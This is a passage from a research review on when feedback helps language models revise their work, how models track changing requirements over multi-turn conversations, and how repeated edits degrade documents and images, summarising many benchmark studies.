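These margins are small, and the two methods ran at different temperatures, 0 for repair and 0.8 for the independent attempts. Llama 3.3 70B's first-attempt score varied between 81.1 and 84.1 per cent across runs with the same initial prompt, so repair's 2.4-point advantage with that model could be noise. Repair used less than half as many tokens with that model, but this was partly because it stopped at the first success, while the independent method generated five programs for every problem.

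The best evidence on frontier models comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, the latest being Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model could submit many answers to a task within one long run. In one version of the experiment, the feedback confirmed only that the answer had been saved. In the other, it showed whether the answer was right, or gave a score on tasks that allowed partial credit.

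On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, further submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. On a set of software engineering tasks, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. Feedback made no significant difference to success on the other three sets, which covered advanced mathematics, command-line work and medical conversations.

Frontier models can therefore improve on their first submission without outside help, but these figures overstate how often a user would end up with a right answer. The main analysis counted a run as successful if any submission was right, even if the model later replaced it. Counting only the last submission lowered the success rate in most of the sets. In the medical conversations, models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

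McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten independent runs that together used the same number of tokens. Splitting the tokens across ten runs raised success on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7 to 60.6 per cent, but only from 62.5 to 65.3 per cent in mathematics. Newer models benefited less from splitting. In mathematics, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with a single long run, though this set had only 12 problems. The ten runs counted as a success if any one of them was right, which assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer.

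The disadvantage of revision in small models seems to shrink as models improve, and on long tasks revision can have the advantage. However, none of these tests involved a user with unstated wishes, and even more capable models can't work out a private preference that nobody has told them about.

### What kind of feedback helps?

Feedback is most useful when it identifies the fault. In Arimbur's tests, models eventually repaired about 77 per cent of errors in which a program used an undefined name, since the error message gives the name. They repaired only about 45 per cent of errors in which the program ran but gave the wrong result.

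RefineBench tests feedback on a wider range of work, including essays and legal questions. It has 1,000 problems, each with a checklist of about ten requirements on average, and an answer passes only if it meets them all. Models had five turns. In self-refinement, they had only their previous answer. In guided refinement, they also learned which requirements it had failed to meet. In a third version, they saw the whole checklist but not which items they had missed. These are the percentages of answers that passed:

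| | First answer | Fifth, no help | Fifth, with checklist | Fifth, told what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |

For Gemini, the checklist alone accounts for 44.5 points of the 63.4-point gap between self-refinement and guided refinement. The model could do most of what the checklist required, but couldn't identify those requirements on its own. When Lee and colleagues gave models only half the items, the models fixed those but still did poorly on the rest. Self-refinement generally gave poor results, with some exceptions, such as Claude Opus 4.1's gain of 7.8 points on law questions.

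The guided scores are probably higher than ordinary feedback would achieve. The researchers and language models wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so naming a missing item can reveal part of the solution. GPT-4.1 both marked the answers and determined which items the feedback listed, so the revisions may partly have suited its marking in particular. Since every version of the test included the earlier answer, the test can't show whether a fresh answer written with the checklist would have been just as good.

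People can also give feedback without words. In a second study of image generation, with 500 participants, Vafa and colleagues let some people steer by choosing between their current picture and two slightly altered versions. A choice among three pictures provides at most log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits of information, but the last picture was still closer to the goal than the first 62.0 per cent of the time, compared with 54.7 per cent when people rewrote their prompts. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust how much the suggestions varied, the figure rose to 74.2 per cent. On abstract tile patterns, which are hard to describe, the figures were 66.8 per cent for choosing pictures, 56.2 per cent for rewriting prompts and 70.7 per cent for choosing pictures with reinforcement learning. Each suggestion preserves much of the current picture and the user decides whether it is an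 improvement, so the method combines partial change with outside information.

### When feedback is worth more than another draft

For a person, the cost of feedback is mostly time. Let *q* be the chance that a fresh draft is acceptable and *r* the chance that a refined one is. If reading a draft takes *t* minutes and writing feedback takes *w*, and attempts are independent, then the expected time to get an acceptable draft is *t*/*q* by regeneration and (*t* + *w*)/*r* by guided refinement. Feedback saves time when

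*r*/*q* > 1 + *w*/*t*

Suppose a toast takes 2 minutes to read, feedback takes 3 minutes to write, and a fresh draft has a 10 per cent chance of being acceptable. Regenerating until a draft is acceptable takes 20 minutes on average. A round of refinement takes 5 minutes, so refining saves time only if each round has more than a 25 per cent chance of success. At 40 per cent, it takes 12.5 minutes on average. Successive refinements are not independent, because each inherits the last one's faults. If the third revision is much like the second, the chance of success has probably fallen and it may be time to start again.

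The evidence favours feedback when the user can name a requirement that the model would be unlikely to guess, and when much of the draft is worth keeping. Regenerating is often better when the feedback says only that something is wrong, or when the whole approach is mistaken. A test that runs automatically makes *w* almost zero, but Verma's results with small models show that even then, feedback can be worse than regenerating if the model has to work from a bad draft.

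A less common option is to add what the user has learned to the request and start afresh. This would pass on the information without anchoring the model to the earlier draft. The studies above generally supplied feedback together with the earlier output, so they can't show how well this option works. It is also unclear from them how much guided refinement gains from the feedback itself, and whether keeping the draft adds to that gain or reduces it.

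An experiment could separate the effect of the draft from the effect of the user's comments. People would bring their own writing tasks, then rate a first draft and comment on it. An editor would turn comments such as "cut the third joke" into requirements that make sense without the draft. A current model would then write four new versions: one from the request alone, one from the request and the draft, one from the request and the comments, and one from all three. Each method would have the same token budget, and users would rate the results without knowing which was which. If including the draft improved the versions written with comments when users had rated it highly, and made them worse when users had rated it poorly, a system could use that rating to decide whether to refine or start again. If versions written from the request and comments did at least as well regardless of the draft's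 rating, the draft would have been useful mainly for showing users what to ask for.

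## Keeping track of a request that unfolds over several turns

Feedback improves an output only if the model keeps following it in later turns, and stops following it once the user takes it back. The requirements in force are the ones that still hold after all the user's additions, withdrawals and changes of mind. If *F*ₜ is the set in force after turn *t*, then

*F*ₜ = (*F*ₜ₋₁ ∖ *W*ₜ) ∪ *A*ₜ

where *W*ₜ contains the requirements the user withdraws or replaces at that turn, and *A*ₜ contains the new ones.

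Suppose a user asks for a five-minute toast for Taylor, then cuts it to two minutes after reading a draft. Next they suggest a joke about golf, then decide against it in the following message. The conversation now mentions two time limits and a golf joke, but only the two-minute limit still applies, because later messages can cancel earlier requests without removing them from the conversation.

Some cases are less clear. "Forget the golf joke" might just cancel the suggestion, or it might ban golf from the toast, which would be a new requirement. If the user then asks for a thank-you card for the party's organisers without saying which earlier constraints still hold, the two-minute limit no longer makes sense, but the rule against mentioning Taylor's divorce presumably still applies.

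### One instruction, split into pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split about 600 complete instructions from existing tests into pieces to measure the effect of receiving a request bit by bit. One is a maths problem about Jay, who needs 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, while 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long Jay needs before the snowball fight, then gives the numbers one at a time. If the melting rate comes last, the answer appears to be 3 hours until the final message changes it to 5.

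A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever best fitted the conversation. As a control, the model under test received all the pieces at once in a bulleted list. Scores with the list averaged 95.1 per cent of those with the original instruction, so the rewording explains little of the results that follow.

The experiment covered 15 models and six kinds of task: programs, database queries, software commands, school maths, table captions and summaries. When the original instruction was split across several turns, scores were on average 39 per cent lower than when it was given whole. Scores fell this much even though a model got credit for its best answer at any turn, including a lucky early guess, as Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) point out in the conference version of *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*.

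Each model tried each instruction ten times under each condition, which let the researchers divide the drop into two parts. With scores from 0 to 100,

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is the score on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between the scores on a good run and a bad one. Aptitude fell by 16 per cent and unreliability rose by 112 per cent, averaged over instructions and models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score on a good run fell from 83 to 71, while the score on a bad run fell from 70 to 20.

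This division can make the loss of ability look smaller than it is. Four of the six tasks are scored only as right or wrong. If a model solves such a task in two to eight of its ten runs, its aptitude and unreliability on that task are both 100. A model could therefore go from solving a task in all ten runs to solving it in only three without any loss of aptitude. The figures show that models can still reach many of the right answers, but not that they usually do.

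Even two turns can cause the problem. In a test with 31 complicated instructions, splitting each one in two raised GPT-4o's unreliability from 19 to 49. But splitting does little harm when a model can deal with each piece separately. In a translation task where each turn supplied two more sentences, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as when they received the whole document at once.

### Early answers and long replies

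Laban and colleagues propose four causes: models answer too early, rely too heavily on their earlier answers, neglect the middle of the conversation, and write long replies that contain their own assumptions.

In programming and maths conversations, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. Answers also grew longer as conversations went on, as if models were patching earlier attempts rather than rewriting them. Even the correct programs from these conversations were 27 per cent longer than correct programs written from a complete instruction. This resembles the anchoring on failed attempts described in the previous section.

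Models had to cite the documents they used in their summaries, so the citations showed which turns they neglected. After eight turns, 20 per cent of citations were to documents from the latest turn and only 8 per cent to those from the second or third. On five of the six tasks, conversations with the shortest replies scored higher than those with the longest. For programs, the scores were 55.3 with the shortest replies and 42.5 with the longest.

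These are mostly correlations. A confusing instruction may lead a model to write at length or guess early, and may also cause the wrong answer. The comparison of reply lengths partly controls for this because it uses runs of the same model on the same instruction.

Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem. Reducing it from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 when the instructions were complete. With split instructions, unreliability was still about 30 even with both the model and the simulated user at temperature 0. Rounding can still alter an early reply at that setting, and later turns build on the altered reply.

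Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards and found an average drop of 33 per cent. On Python programming, some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent.

### When the user changes their mind

The simulated users in those experiments added details but never took anything back. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Intent-Eval, a test that adds changes of mind to 414 of the same split tasks. In one, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound. Partway through, the user suggests that the chef bought two bags, then either accepts or rejects the change. The right answer is $150 if the user accepts it and $300 if not. In another version, the user asks two harmless questions, such as why the number of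 bags matters.

Only the model's last answer counts. These are the average percentages of correct answers for eight models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5:

| | One message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 91.7 | 55.4 |
| Harmless questions | not tested | 51.0 |
| Change suggested and accepted | 85.1 | 49.9 |
| Change suggested and rejected | 84.2 | 47.4 |

Models scored 90.9 per cent when the request stated the new version from the start, so the new tasks were not much harder in themselves. A rejected suggestion lowered scores by 7.5 points in a single message and 8.1 points over several turns, so its effect doesn't depend on a long conversation. This loss is in addition to the much larger one from splitting the request.

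Models sometimes use a value that the user has explicitly rejected. In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny earns $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks. The user suggested raising Jairus's rate to $0.90 and then withdrew the suggestion. GPT-5.6-Luna used $0.90 anyway and answered that Jairus earns $8 more than Jenny, when the right answer is $6.

To see how common this was, Chen and colleagues looked at cases that a model got right without a suggestion but wrong after a rejected one. The rejected content appeared in 59.6 per cent of these wrong answers. They also searched explanations and code comments, so that figure could include answers that mentioned the rejected value only to dismiss it. Accuracy fell further with repeated suggestions. After four rejected suggestions, it had fallen by an average of 20.8 points in four of the models, compared with 8.1 points after four rounds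 of harmless questions.

Some models still did well on programming when the request unfolded over several turns. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 96 per cent in one message, 93 per cent over several turns and 85 per cent after a rejected change. DeepSeek-V4-Flash never fell below 86 per cent. However, the only change in the programming tasks was to the name of a function, which leaves the rest of the program the same. Claude Sonnet 5, also a recent model, was less steady and fell from 88 to 58 per cent when the user asked the harmless questions.

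Switching to a related task seems to be harder for models than receiving a new detail. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested three kinds of change, separately and together. A user looking for a restaurant in New York might add that they are vegan (an added detail), change the location to Brooklyn (a revision) or move on to booking a table (a switch). GPT-5.5 solved 99.0 per cent of school maths problems when each was given in a single message. It solved 96.0 per cent with two added details, 97.0 per cent with two revisions, 87.5 per cent with two switches and 80.5 per cent with two of each.

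The loss from added details is surprisingly small compared with the much larger losses in the split-instruction experiments, perhaps partly because the user in this test added details only twice. The models are also newer than those in the original experiment, although several recent models still lost around 20 points on split maths problems in Intent-Eval.

### Redirecting a coding agent

An agent that edits a large program can do a great deal of work before the user changes direction. Tack and colleagues tested this on 50 software engineering tasks from SWE-Bench Verified. Whenever the agent submitted its work, a program sent it the next message from a script, so the new instructions arrived between attempts rather than in the middle of one. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with a single message and with six changes:

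| | Single message | Six changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86 | 80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80 | 62 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72 | 0 |

There were only 50 tasks, so GPT-5.5's drop amounts to three of them. GPT-5.1 often used up its allowance of 100 tool calls per turn, so its score of zero doesn't mean it misunderstood every request. Tack and colleagues found that agents used most of these calls to search through files and fewer than 4% to run or edit code. An agent with a larger allowance might have recovered.

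The users in Tack and colleagues' experiment followed a script whatever the agent had done, so the experiment can't measure how well agents respond to real users. Real users may redirect agents differently, for example by interrupting an edit halfway through or telling the agent that it has misunderstood them. Tack and colleagues cite *SWE-chat*, a 2026 study of real people's sessions with coding agents, as evidence that users do revise details and change tasks.

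### Unreliable models or misunderstood users?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that models score lower when a request is split across turns, but dispute Laban and colleagues' explanation that models become unreliable. They blame a mismatch between how people express themselves and how models interpret them. Companies train models to be helpful, so a model given an incomplete request fills the gaps with what an average user would want. If the user then sends another detail without objecting, the model may take that as approval of its guess.

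Liu and colleagues separate understanding a request from carrying it out. If *C* is the conversation, *I* a possible intent and *R* a response, then

*P*(*R* | *C*) = Σ_I *P*(*R* | *I*) × *P*(*I* | *C*)

The first factor is how likely the model is to give that response if the intent is *I*, and the second is how likely it is to infer *I* from the conversation. Suppose a model solves a task 95 per cent of the time when it infers the right intent and never otherwise. If it infers the right intent 60 per cent of the time, it succeeds 57 per cent of the time. On this account, the second factor causes nearly all the loss. The formula assumes that once the model has inferred the intent, the rest of the conversation does not affect its answer. This assumption fails if earlier answers can distract a model that has understood the request.

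The two sides also disagree about the simulated users. Liu and colleagues say these users were too passive, because a real person would correct a wrong assumption. Laban and colleagues think the simulation was easier than real life, because the users always supplied every necessary detail by the end and never gave up in frustration.

Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models or better training alone can't close the gap, because the conversation lacks information about what the user means. This is plausible halfway through a conversation, but by the last turn of a split instruction the model has all the information, and it usually succeeds when given the same pieces in a list. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, conclude that the problem is how models behave in conversation, not what they can do. They trained five small models to reach 92 to 100 per cent of their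 original single-message accuracy on split maths problems. This doesn't rule out a mismatch between user and model, since the models may have learned how the simulated user in their training talks.

Liu and colleagues' main evidence is that scores rise when a second model rewrites the conversation as one clear request. The answering model then sees only that request, without its own earlier wrong answers. The improvement could therefore come from removing those answers or from clarifying what the user wants.

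Tack and colleagues provide some evidence for both explanations. They asked GPT-5.1 to state the user's current intent at the end of each turn. Another model judged these statements correct at least 96 per cent of the time after the user added or revised details, but only 82 per cent after two switches of task, so the model did misunderstand users, mainly after switches. In a separate test on database queries, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the correct current requirements at every turn. Its score after switches rose from 65 to 75 per cent, but it had scored 80 per cent with a single message, so correct requirements removed only some of the loss.

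An experiment could separate the explanations by independently varying whether the user corrects wrong assumptions and whether the model can see its own earlier answers. Every conversation would contain the same requirements by the last turn, and the model would list them before answering. If corrections closed most of the gap while the earlier answers remained visible, that would favour the mismatch explanation. If removing the earlier answers closed it even when the user corrected nothing, reliance on those answers would be the better explanation. If the model listed the requirements correctly but still answered wrongly, that would also count against a simple misunderstanding.

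### Restating, rewriting and retraining

The simplest remedy is to repeat the requirements. Laban and colleagues tried repeating all the requirements so far at every turn, and repeating them once at the end. Repeating them at the end worked better, but in practice nobody knows which turn will be the last. The final message also included the extra information that the model's earlier answers were wrong. Warning models that details might arrive gradually improved scores by only about 1 per cent.

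The table compares these and other remedies. The numbers are average scores, and the rows come from different tests, so the useful comparison is across each row:

| Remedy | Model | Several turns | With remedy | One message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat requirements every turn | GPT-4o | 59.1 | 65.3 | 93.0 |
| Repeat requirements at the end | GPT-4o | 59.1 | 76.6 | 93.0 |
| Add a plain summary | GPT-4o-mini | 53.6 | 54.7 | 86.9 |
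| Rewrite as one request | GPT-4o-mini | 53.6 | 73.9 | 86.9 |
| Rewrite as one request | GPT-5.2 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 91.1 |
| Self-distillation, maths only | Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7 | 71.7 | 71.5 |
| Self-distillation, with changes of mind | Average of four models | 40.3 | 51.1 | 84.7 |

(Liu and colleagues print 92.7 as GPT-5.2's single-message average, but the scores they list for the four tasks average 91.1.)

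Their rewriting method needs examples, so they collected five failed conversations for each kind of task, paired each with the complete instruction, and had a model work out general rules from the differences. One rule was to use only details the user had supplied and ignore the assistant's guesses. A second model then followed these rules to rewrite new conversations. The plain summary, which had no such rules, helped far less.

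Users can do something similar without special software. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has told it, then pasting the result into a new conversation. Judging by their bulleted-list control, this could recover most of the loss, but the researchers had checked those lists carefully. If the model's summary includes a requirement the user has dropped, the new conversation starts with the same mistake, so it helps to read the summary before pasting it.

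Another approach keeps the conversation but scores each piece of the request for its relevance to the task. *SeDT* (Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues, 2026) used this method and improved average performance by up to 37.7 per cent. However, a relevance score doesn't show whether a requirement still applies. If a user changes "New York" to "Brooklyn", both places are relevant to finding a restaurant, but the user now wants one in Brooklyn.

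Self-distillation changes the model itself. Engineers use two copies of the same model, one as a teacher and one as a student. The teacher sees the complete, current request in a single message, while the student sees the whole conversation and writes an answer. At each token of that answer, the program compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token. It then adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. If *p* is the teacher's distribution, *q* the student's and *m* their average, the difference at each token is

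JS(*p*, *q*) = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*)

where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The result is zero when the two copies agree exactly. After training, the student works alone and needs no rewritten request.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec's version first trains the model to hold back an answer while details are missing. The student then learns from an answer the teacher has written. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first stage alone raised accuracy on split maths problems from 44.7 to 55.6 per cent, and the full method raised it to 71.7. The main tests used a cooperative user who never changed their mind.

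Chen and colleagues' version in Intent-Eval also covers users who change their minds. The teacher gets the original request if the user rejects a suggestion, and the new request if the user accepts it. Accuracy rose by an average of 10.8 points across four models and four kinds of task, compared with 7.1 points for ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's correct answers.

### Learning when a requirement has lapsed

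The overall gain hides a weakness. These are the average scores over several turns for the four models in Chen and colleagues' training experiment:

| | No change | Change accepted | Change rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1 | 41.0 | 31.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.6 | 43.0 | 39.1 |
| Self-distillation | 59.4 | 50.9 | 38.6 |

Self-distillation was clearly better than ordinary fine-tuning when users accepted a change, but no better when they rejected one. The performance drop from a rejected suggestion, compared with no suggestion, grew from 14.6 to 20.9 points. The models became better at following conversations in general, but not at ignoring what the user had rejected. All four models were fairly small, so a larger one might learn more from the same training.

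These tests also cover only changes that the user announces, but requirements can lapse without anyone withdrawing them. Suppose the user wanted a two-minute toast because the restaurant closes at ten, and later mentions that the party has moved to a friend's house. The reason for the limit no longer applies, but the user may have come to like a short toast, so a model could be wrong either to keep the limit or to silently drop it.

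It is therefore unknown whether models can learn to recognise when a requirement has lapsed, rather than just phrases such as "ignore that revision". A good test would use people working on their own tasks, including coding tasks they redirect partway through. After each turn, participants would privately mark which requirements still held, which had lapsed and which they were unsure about. Researchers would train a model on some kinds of change and test it on others, including unannounced changes.

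To succeed, the model would have to do as well after a requirement lapsed as in a matching conversation that never mentioned it. It would also have to keep following the requirements that still held, because a model that forgot old instructions would pass the first test. Where users were unsure, the model should ask. If the model could list the current requirements correctly but still followed lapsed ones, better tracking alone would not be enough.

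## Editing the same work repeatedly without damaging it

An edit to an existing work succeeds if everything that has to change ends up right and everything else stays as it was. A model can keep track of every requirement in a long conversation and still fail, because it may damage the work each time it reproduces it.

*D* is often larger than the request suggests. If a speaker learns that Taylor worked at the company for 30 years rather than 20, a later joke about "two decades of terrible coffee" has to change too. In *The Last Mile Is the File*, Wu and Wu (2026) tested three AI systems on 170 tasks of this kind with spreadsheets, presentations and documents. At least 92 per cent of the files were valid, but none of the outputs they checked met every condition for its task. Some spreadsheets had the right new number but had lost the formula that calculated it. The checks were automatic,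 and a person might have accepted some of the files.

### Why reproducing the whole work causes damage

Many models edit a work by regenerating all of it. A language model that changes one paragraph this way must also copy every other token. If it has a 99.99 per cent chance of copying each token correctly, it will copy a 5,000-token document without error only about 61 per cent of the time. The user will probably read only the new paragraph and may miss errors elsewhere.

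Many image editors can also damage a picture by compressing it into a smaller set of numbers before editing and expanding it afterward. *Déjà-VAE* (2026) tested this step alone by compressing and expanding 179 images 25 times without editing them. With the standard method for Stable Diffusion 1.5, fidelity fell by 12.48 decibels between rounds 5 and 25, which means the squared error per pixel grew about 18-fold. An improved method lost only 0.57 decibels, but the editing model itself can still damage the picture.

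Small losses add up. If each edit damages a share *d* of the content that is still intact, the share left intact after *n* edits is

(1 − *d*)ⁿ

If each edit damages 1 per cent of the remaining intact content (*d* = 0.01), about 18 per cent is damaged after 20 edits (1 − 0.99²⁰), even though any two consecutive versions are 99 per cent the same.

### Twenty edits in 52 professions

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) measures this damage without needing a correct answer for every edit. Its test, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Every editing task has a second instruction that reverses it. In one, a model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would return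 the original ledger. Each instruction starts a new session, so the model can't look back at earlier versions.

A separate program for each domain compares the result with the original. For recipes, ingredients and steps each count for 40 per cent of the score and tips for 20 per cent. Changing "200 g" of butter to "0.2 kg" costs nothing, while changing it to "800 g" costs a lot. Ten round trips make 20 edits. These are some of the average scores out of 100:

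| | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The top three models, all frontier models at the time, corrupted an average of 25 per cent of document content by this measure, compared with about 50 per cent across all 19 models. Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Scores after two edits predicted later scores poorly. For example, GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 began almost level but finished 16 points apart.

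Most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 19-point loss came from severe failures, although steady damage of 1 per cent per edit would produce a similar total. In 38 per cent of its runs, it lost 10 points or more in at least one round trip, and these failures accounted for 86 per cent of its total loss. By rough arithmetic, the affected runs lost an average of over 40 points to severe failures, while smaller errors took less than 3 points from the average run. A user who checks the first few versions may therefore find nothing wrong and stop checking. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which counting the entries could reveal, while frontier models more often left an entry in place but got it wrong.

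The 25 per cent figure comes from a harder test than making 20 small corrections, so it does not estimate the damage those would cause. Many of the tasks reorganise a whole document, which the models found harder than local changes, and nobody checks the work between steps. The models also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of irrelevant documents, and removing these raised GPT 5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8. GPT 5.4 also did worse on longer documents, finishing at 91.4 on those of about 1,000 tokens and at 59.9 on those of 10,000. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up from Microsoft, the researchers' employer, describes the benchmark as a stress test and points out that commercial systems can add checks that reduce the damage.

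No DELEGATE-52 scores for later models appear to have been published. Later models probably do better, since only 16 months separate GPT 4o from GPT 5.4. *WordEval* (2026) offers some newer evidence from single edits to Word documents. Opus 5, a later Anthropic model, produced 59 valid but incorrect documents. Only five of these had a misplaced or unrequested change as their main fault. More often, the model made the requested change incorrectly, such as by choosing the wrong style of shadow. But the test recorded only one type of fault per document and did not measure how damage builds up over repeated edits.

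### Eight edits to a picture

Images seem to deteriorate faster than documents. In a small version of the DELEGATE-52 test, the best of nine image models scored about 30 out of 100 after 20 edits, although image and document scores are only roughly comparable.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MTEdit*, published a larger comparison in October 2026, using 100 sequences of eight edits. An automatic judge scored from 0 to 10 how well each model followed the latest instruction and how consistent the picture remained with the original, apart from the requested changes. Two other programs rated visual quality from 0 to 5. These are the scores of four commercial editors after the first and eighth edits:

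| | Instruction | Consistency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 9.75 → 8.83 | 9.79 → 7.51 | 4.17 → 4.05 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.65 → 7.99 | 9.58 → 6.80 | 4.19 → 4.20 |
| GPT Image 2 | 9.02 → 7.11 | 8.72 → 5.81 | 4.22 → 4.17 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 9.73 → 6.38 | 9.60 → 4.52 | 4.27 → 3.75 |

The scoring rules make the decline look steeper. If the instruction or consistency score fell below 6 at any turn, both counted as 0 for the rest of the sequence. An average of 7.51 could therefore mean that most pictures were still good and about a fifth had failed earlier. The quality score was never set to 0 this way, so changes in it are not directly comparable with changes in the other two.

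### Better-looking but less faithful

Even without that rule, quality can hold steady or rise while fidelity falls, because a quality score usually depends only on the latest picture. Suppose someone asks an editing model to remove a chair from a photograph of their grandmother in the kitchen, and the model also smooths her skin and brightens the room. People who had never seen the original might prefer the new picture.

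Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *EdiVal-Agent*, which tested 16 editors on 572 photographs, with three edits each. A program that predicts human preferences scored the originals about 4.4 on average and GPT-Image-1's versions 6.6 after the third edit. Yet GPT-Image-1 was the least consistent commercial model tested. Its successor, GPT-Image-1.5, was much more consistent, and the average preference score of its versions after the third edit differed from the originals' by only 0.15.

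Comparing each version only with the previous one can also be misleading. In *Agent Banana*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noticed that areas nobody had asked to change drifted towards textures the image model tends to produce. For several editors, the measured similarity between these areas and the previous version rose from turn to turn, even as the pictures became less faithful to the originals. Ye and colleagues suggest that repeated redrawing changes the background less each time, which raises the score.

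As a simplified example of how this could happen, suppose the grain in a photograph has a strength of 100, the model tends to produce 40, and each edit closes a quarter of the remaining gap. The first three edits reduce the grain to 85, 73.75 and about 65.3. The change per edit shrinks from 15 to 11.25 to about 8.4, so consecutive versions look increasingly alike, but the total change from the original grows from 15 to 26.25 to about 34.7.

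### One edit at a time, or all at once?

Combining several requests in one prompt might reduce any damage that redrawing causes, because the work then goes through the model only once. Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared this with making one edit at a time, measuring how well models followed instructions after three edits. Nano Banana did better with separate edits, while Qwen-Image-Edit did better with a single combined prompt.

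Nano Banana got 70.7 per cent of first edits right, and all three edits in a row right 35.35 per cent of the time. If each edit had an independent 70.7 per cent chance of success, the figure would be 35.34 per cent, so working on its own output seems to have done little harm. Qwen-Image-Edit got 72.9 per cent of first edits right, which would give 38.7 per cent after three edits on the same assumption, but its actual rate was 22.6 per cent. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to exposure bias, where a model trained on real pictures does worse when its input is a picture it has made.

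This comparison measured only whether the models made the requested changes, so making the edits one at a time could still preserve the rest of the image less well, even with Nano Banana. Users can also combine requests only if they know in advance what they want. Someone who decides to change the curtains after seeing the new sofa could return to the original photograph and request both changes together, but the model may then draw a different sofa.

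### Going back to the original

Dorfman, Goren and colleagues (2026), in *ACEdit*, tested several remedies in October 2026 on 252 real photographs, each with a sequence of ten edits. They used FLUX.2 Klein, an image editor with publicly available weights. An automatic judge scored the final pictures from 1 to 5:

| Method | Consistency | Instructions followed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original editor | 3.03 | 3.31 | 2.73 |
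| Restore pixels that barely changed | 3.32 | 3.29 | 2.90 |
| Train on five-edit sequences | 3.29 | 3.25 | 3.23 |
| Train on ten-edit sequences | 3.85 | 3.38 | 3.19 |
| The same, with the original picture also visible | 4.08 | 2.80 | 3.46 |

Giving the trained editor the original picture at every turn produced the best consistency but the worst instruction following. In one sequence, a stool the editor had turned yellow at the third edit was blue again by the sixth. The editor received only the latest instruction, so nothing in its input distinguished earlier edits from accidental damage. Supplying the full list of edits along with the original would provide that information, but the list gets longer and harder to follow with every turn.

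### Restricting what can change

Software can also restrict the model to the part of the picture being edited. The Agent Banana system finds the object to edit, cuts out the area around it, sends only that piece through the image model and blends the result back in. On 96 sessions of three edits to high-resolution photographs, its similarity score for unedited areas was 0.84 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for Nano Banana Pro used alone. But it followed instructions less well, scoring 0.849 against 0.911. The similarity score covers only the pixels that changed least at each edit, so it could miss larger damage.

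A tight boundary also works badly when an edit has effects beyond it. Adding a lamp to a dark room should light the walls, and removing a person should remove their shadow. If the boundary excludes the shadow, the system wrongly preserves it. Restoring pixels after the edit has a similar weakness. In the ACEdit tests, this method left pale, blocky patches where traces of earlier pictures had survived.

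### Exact changes instead of rewriting

When editing text or code, a model can specify an exact change, such as replacing "20 years" with "30 years" in one sentence, and ordinary software can apply it. The software leaves every other character unchanged, however long the document is.

When Laban, Schnabel and Neville gave four models tools for running code and editing files in DELEGATE-52, the models' final scores fell by an average of 6 points. The models often used the tools to write out whole files again, and GPT 5.4 did so slightly more often than it edited them with code. Many of the tasks also required understanding and reorganising the text, which can't be done with a few replacements. The experiment therefore shows that access to tools is not enough, but it doesn't test what happens when a model can make only exact changes.

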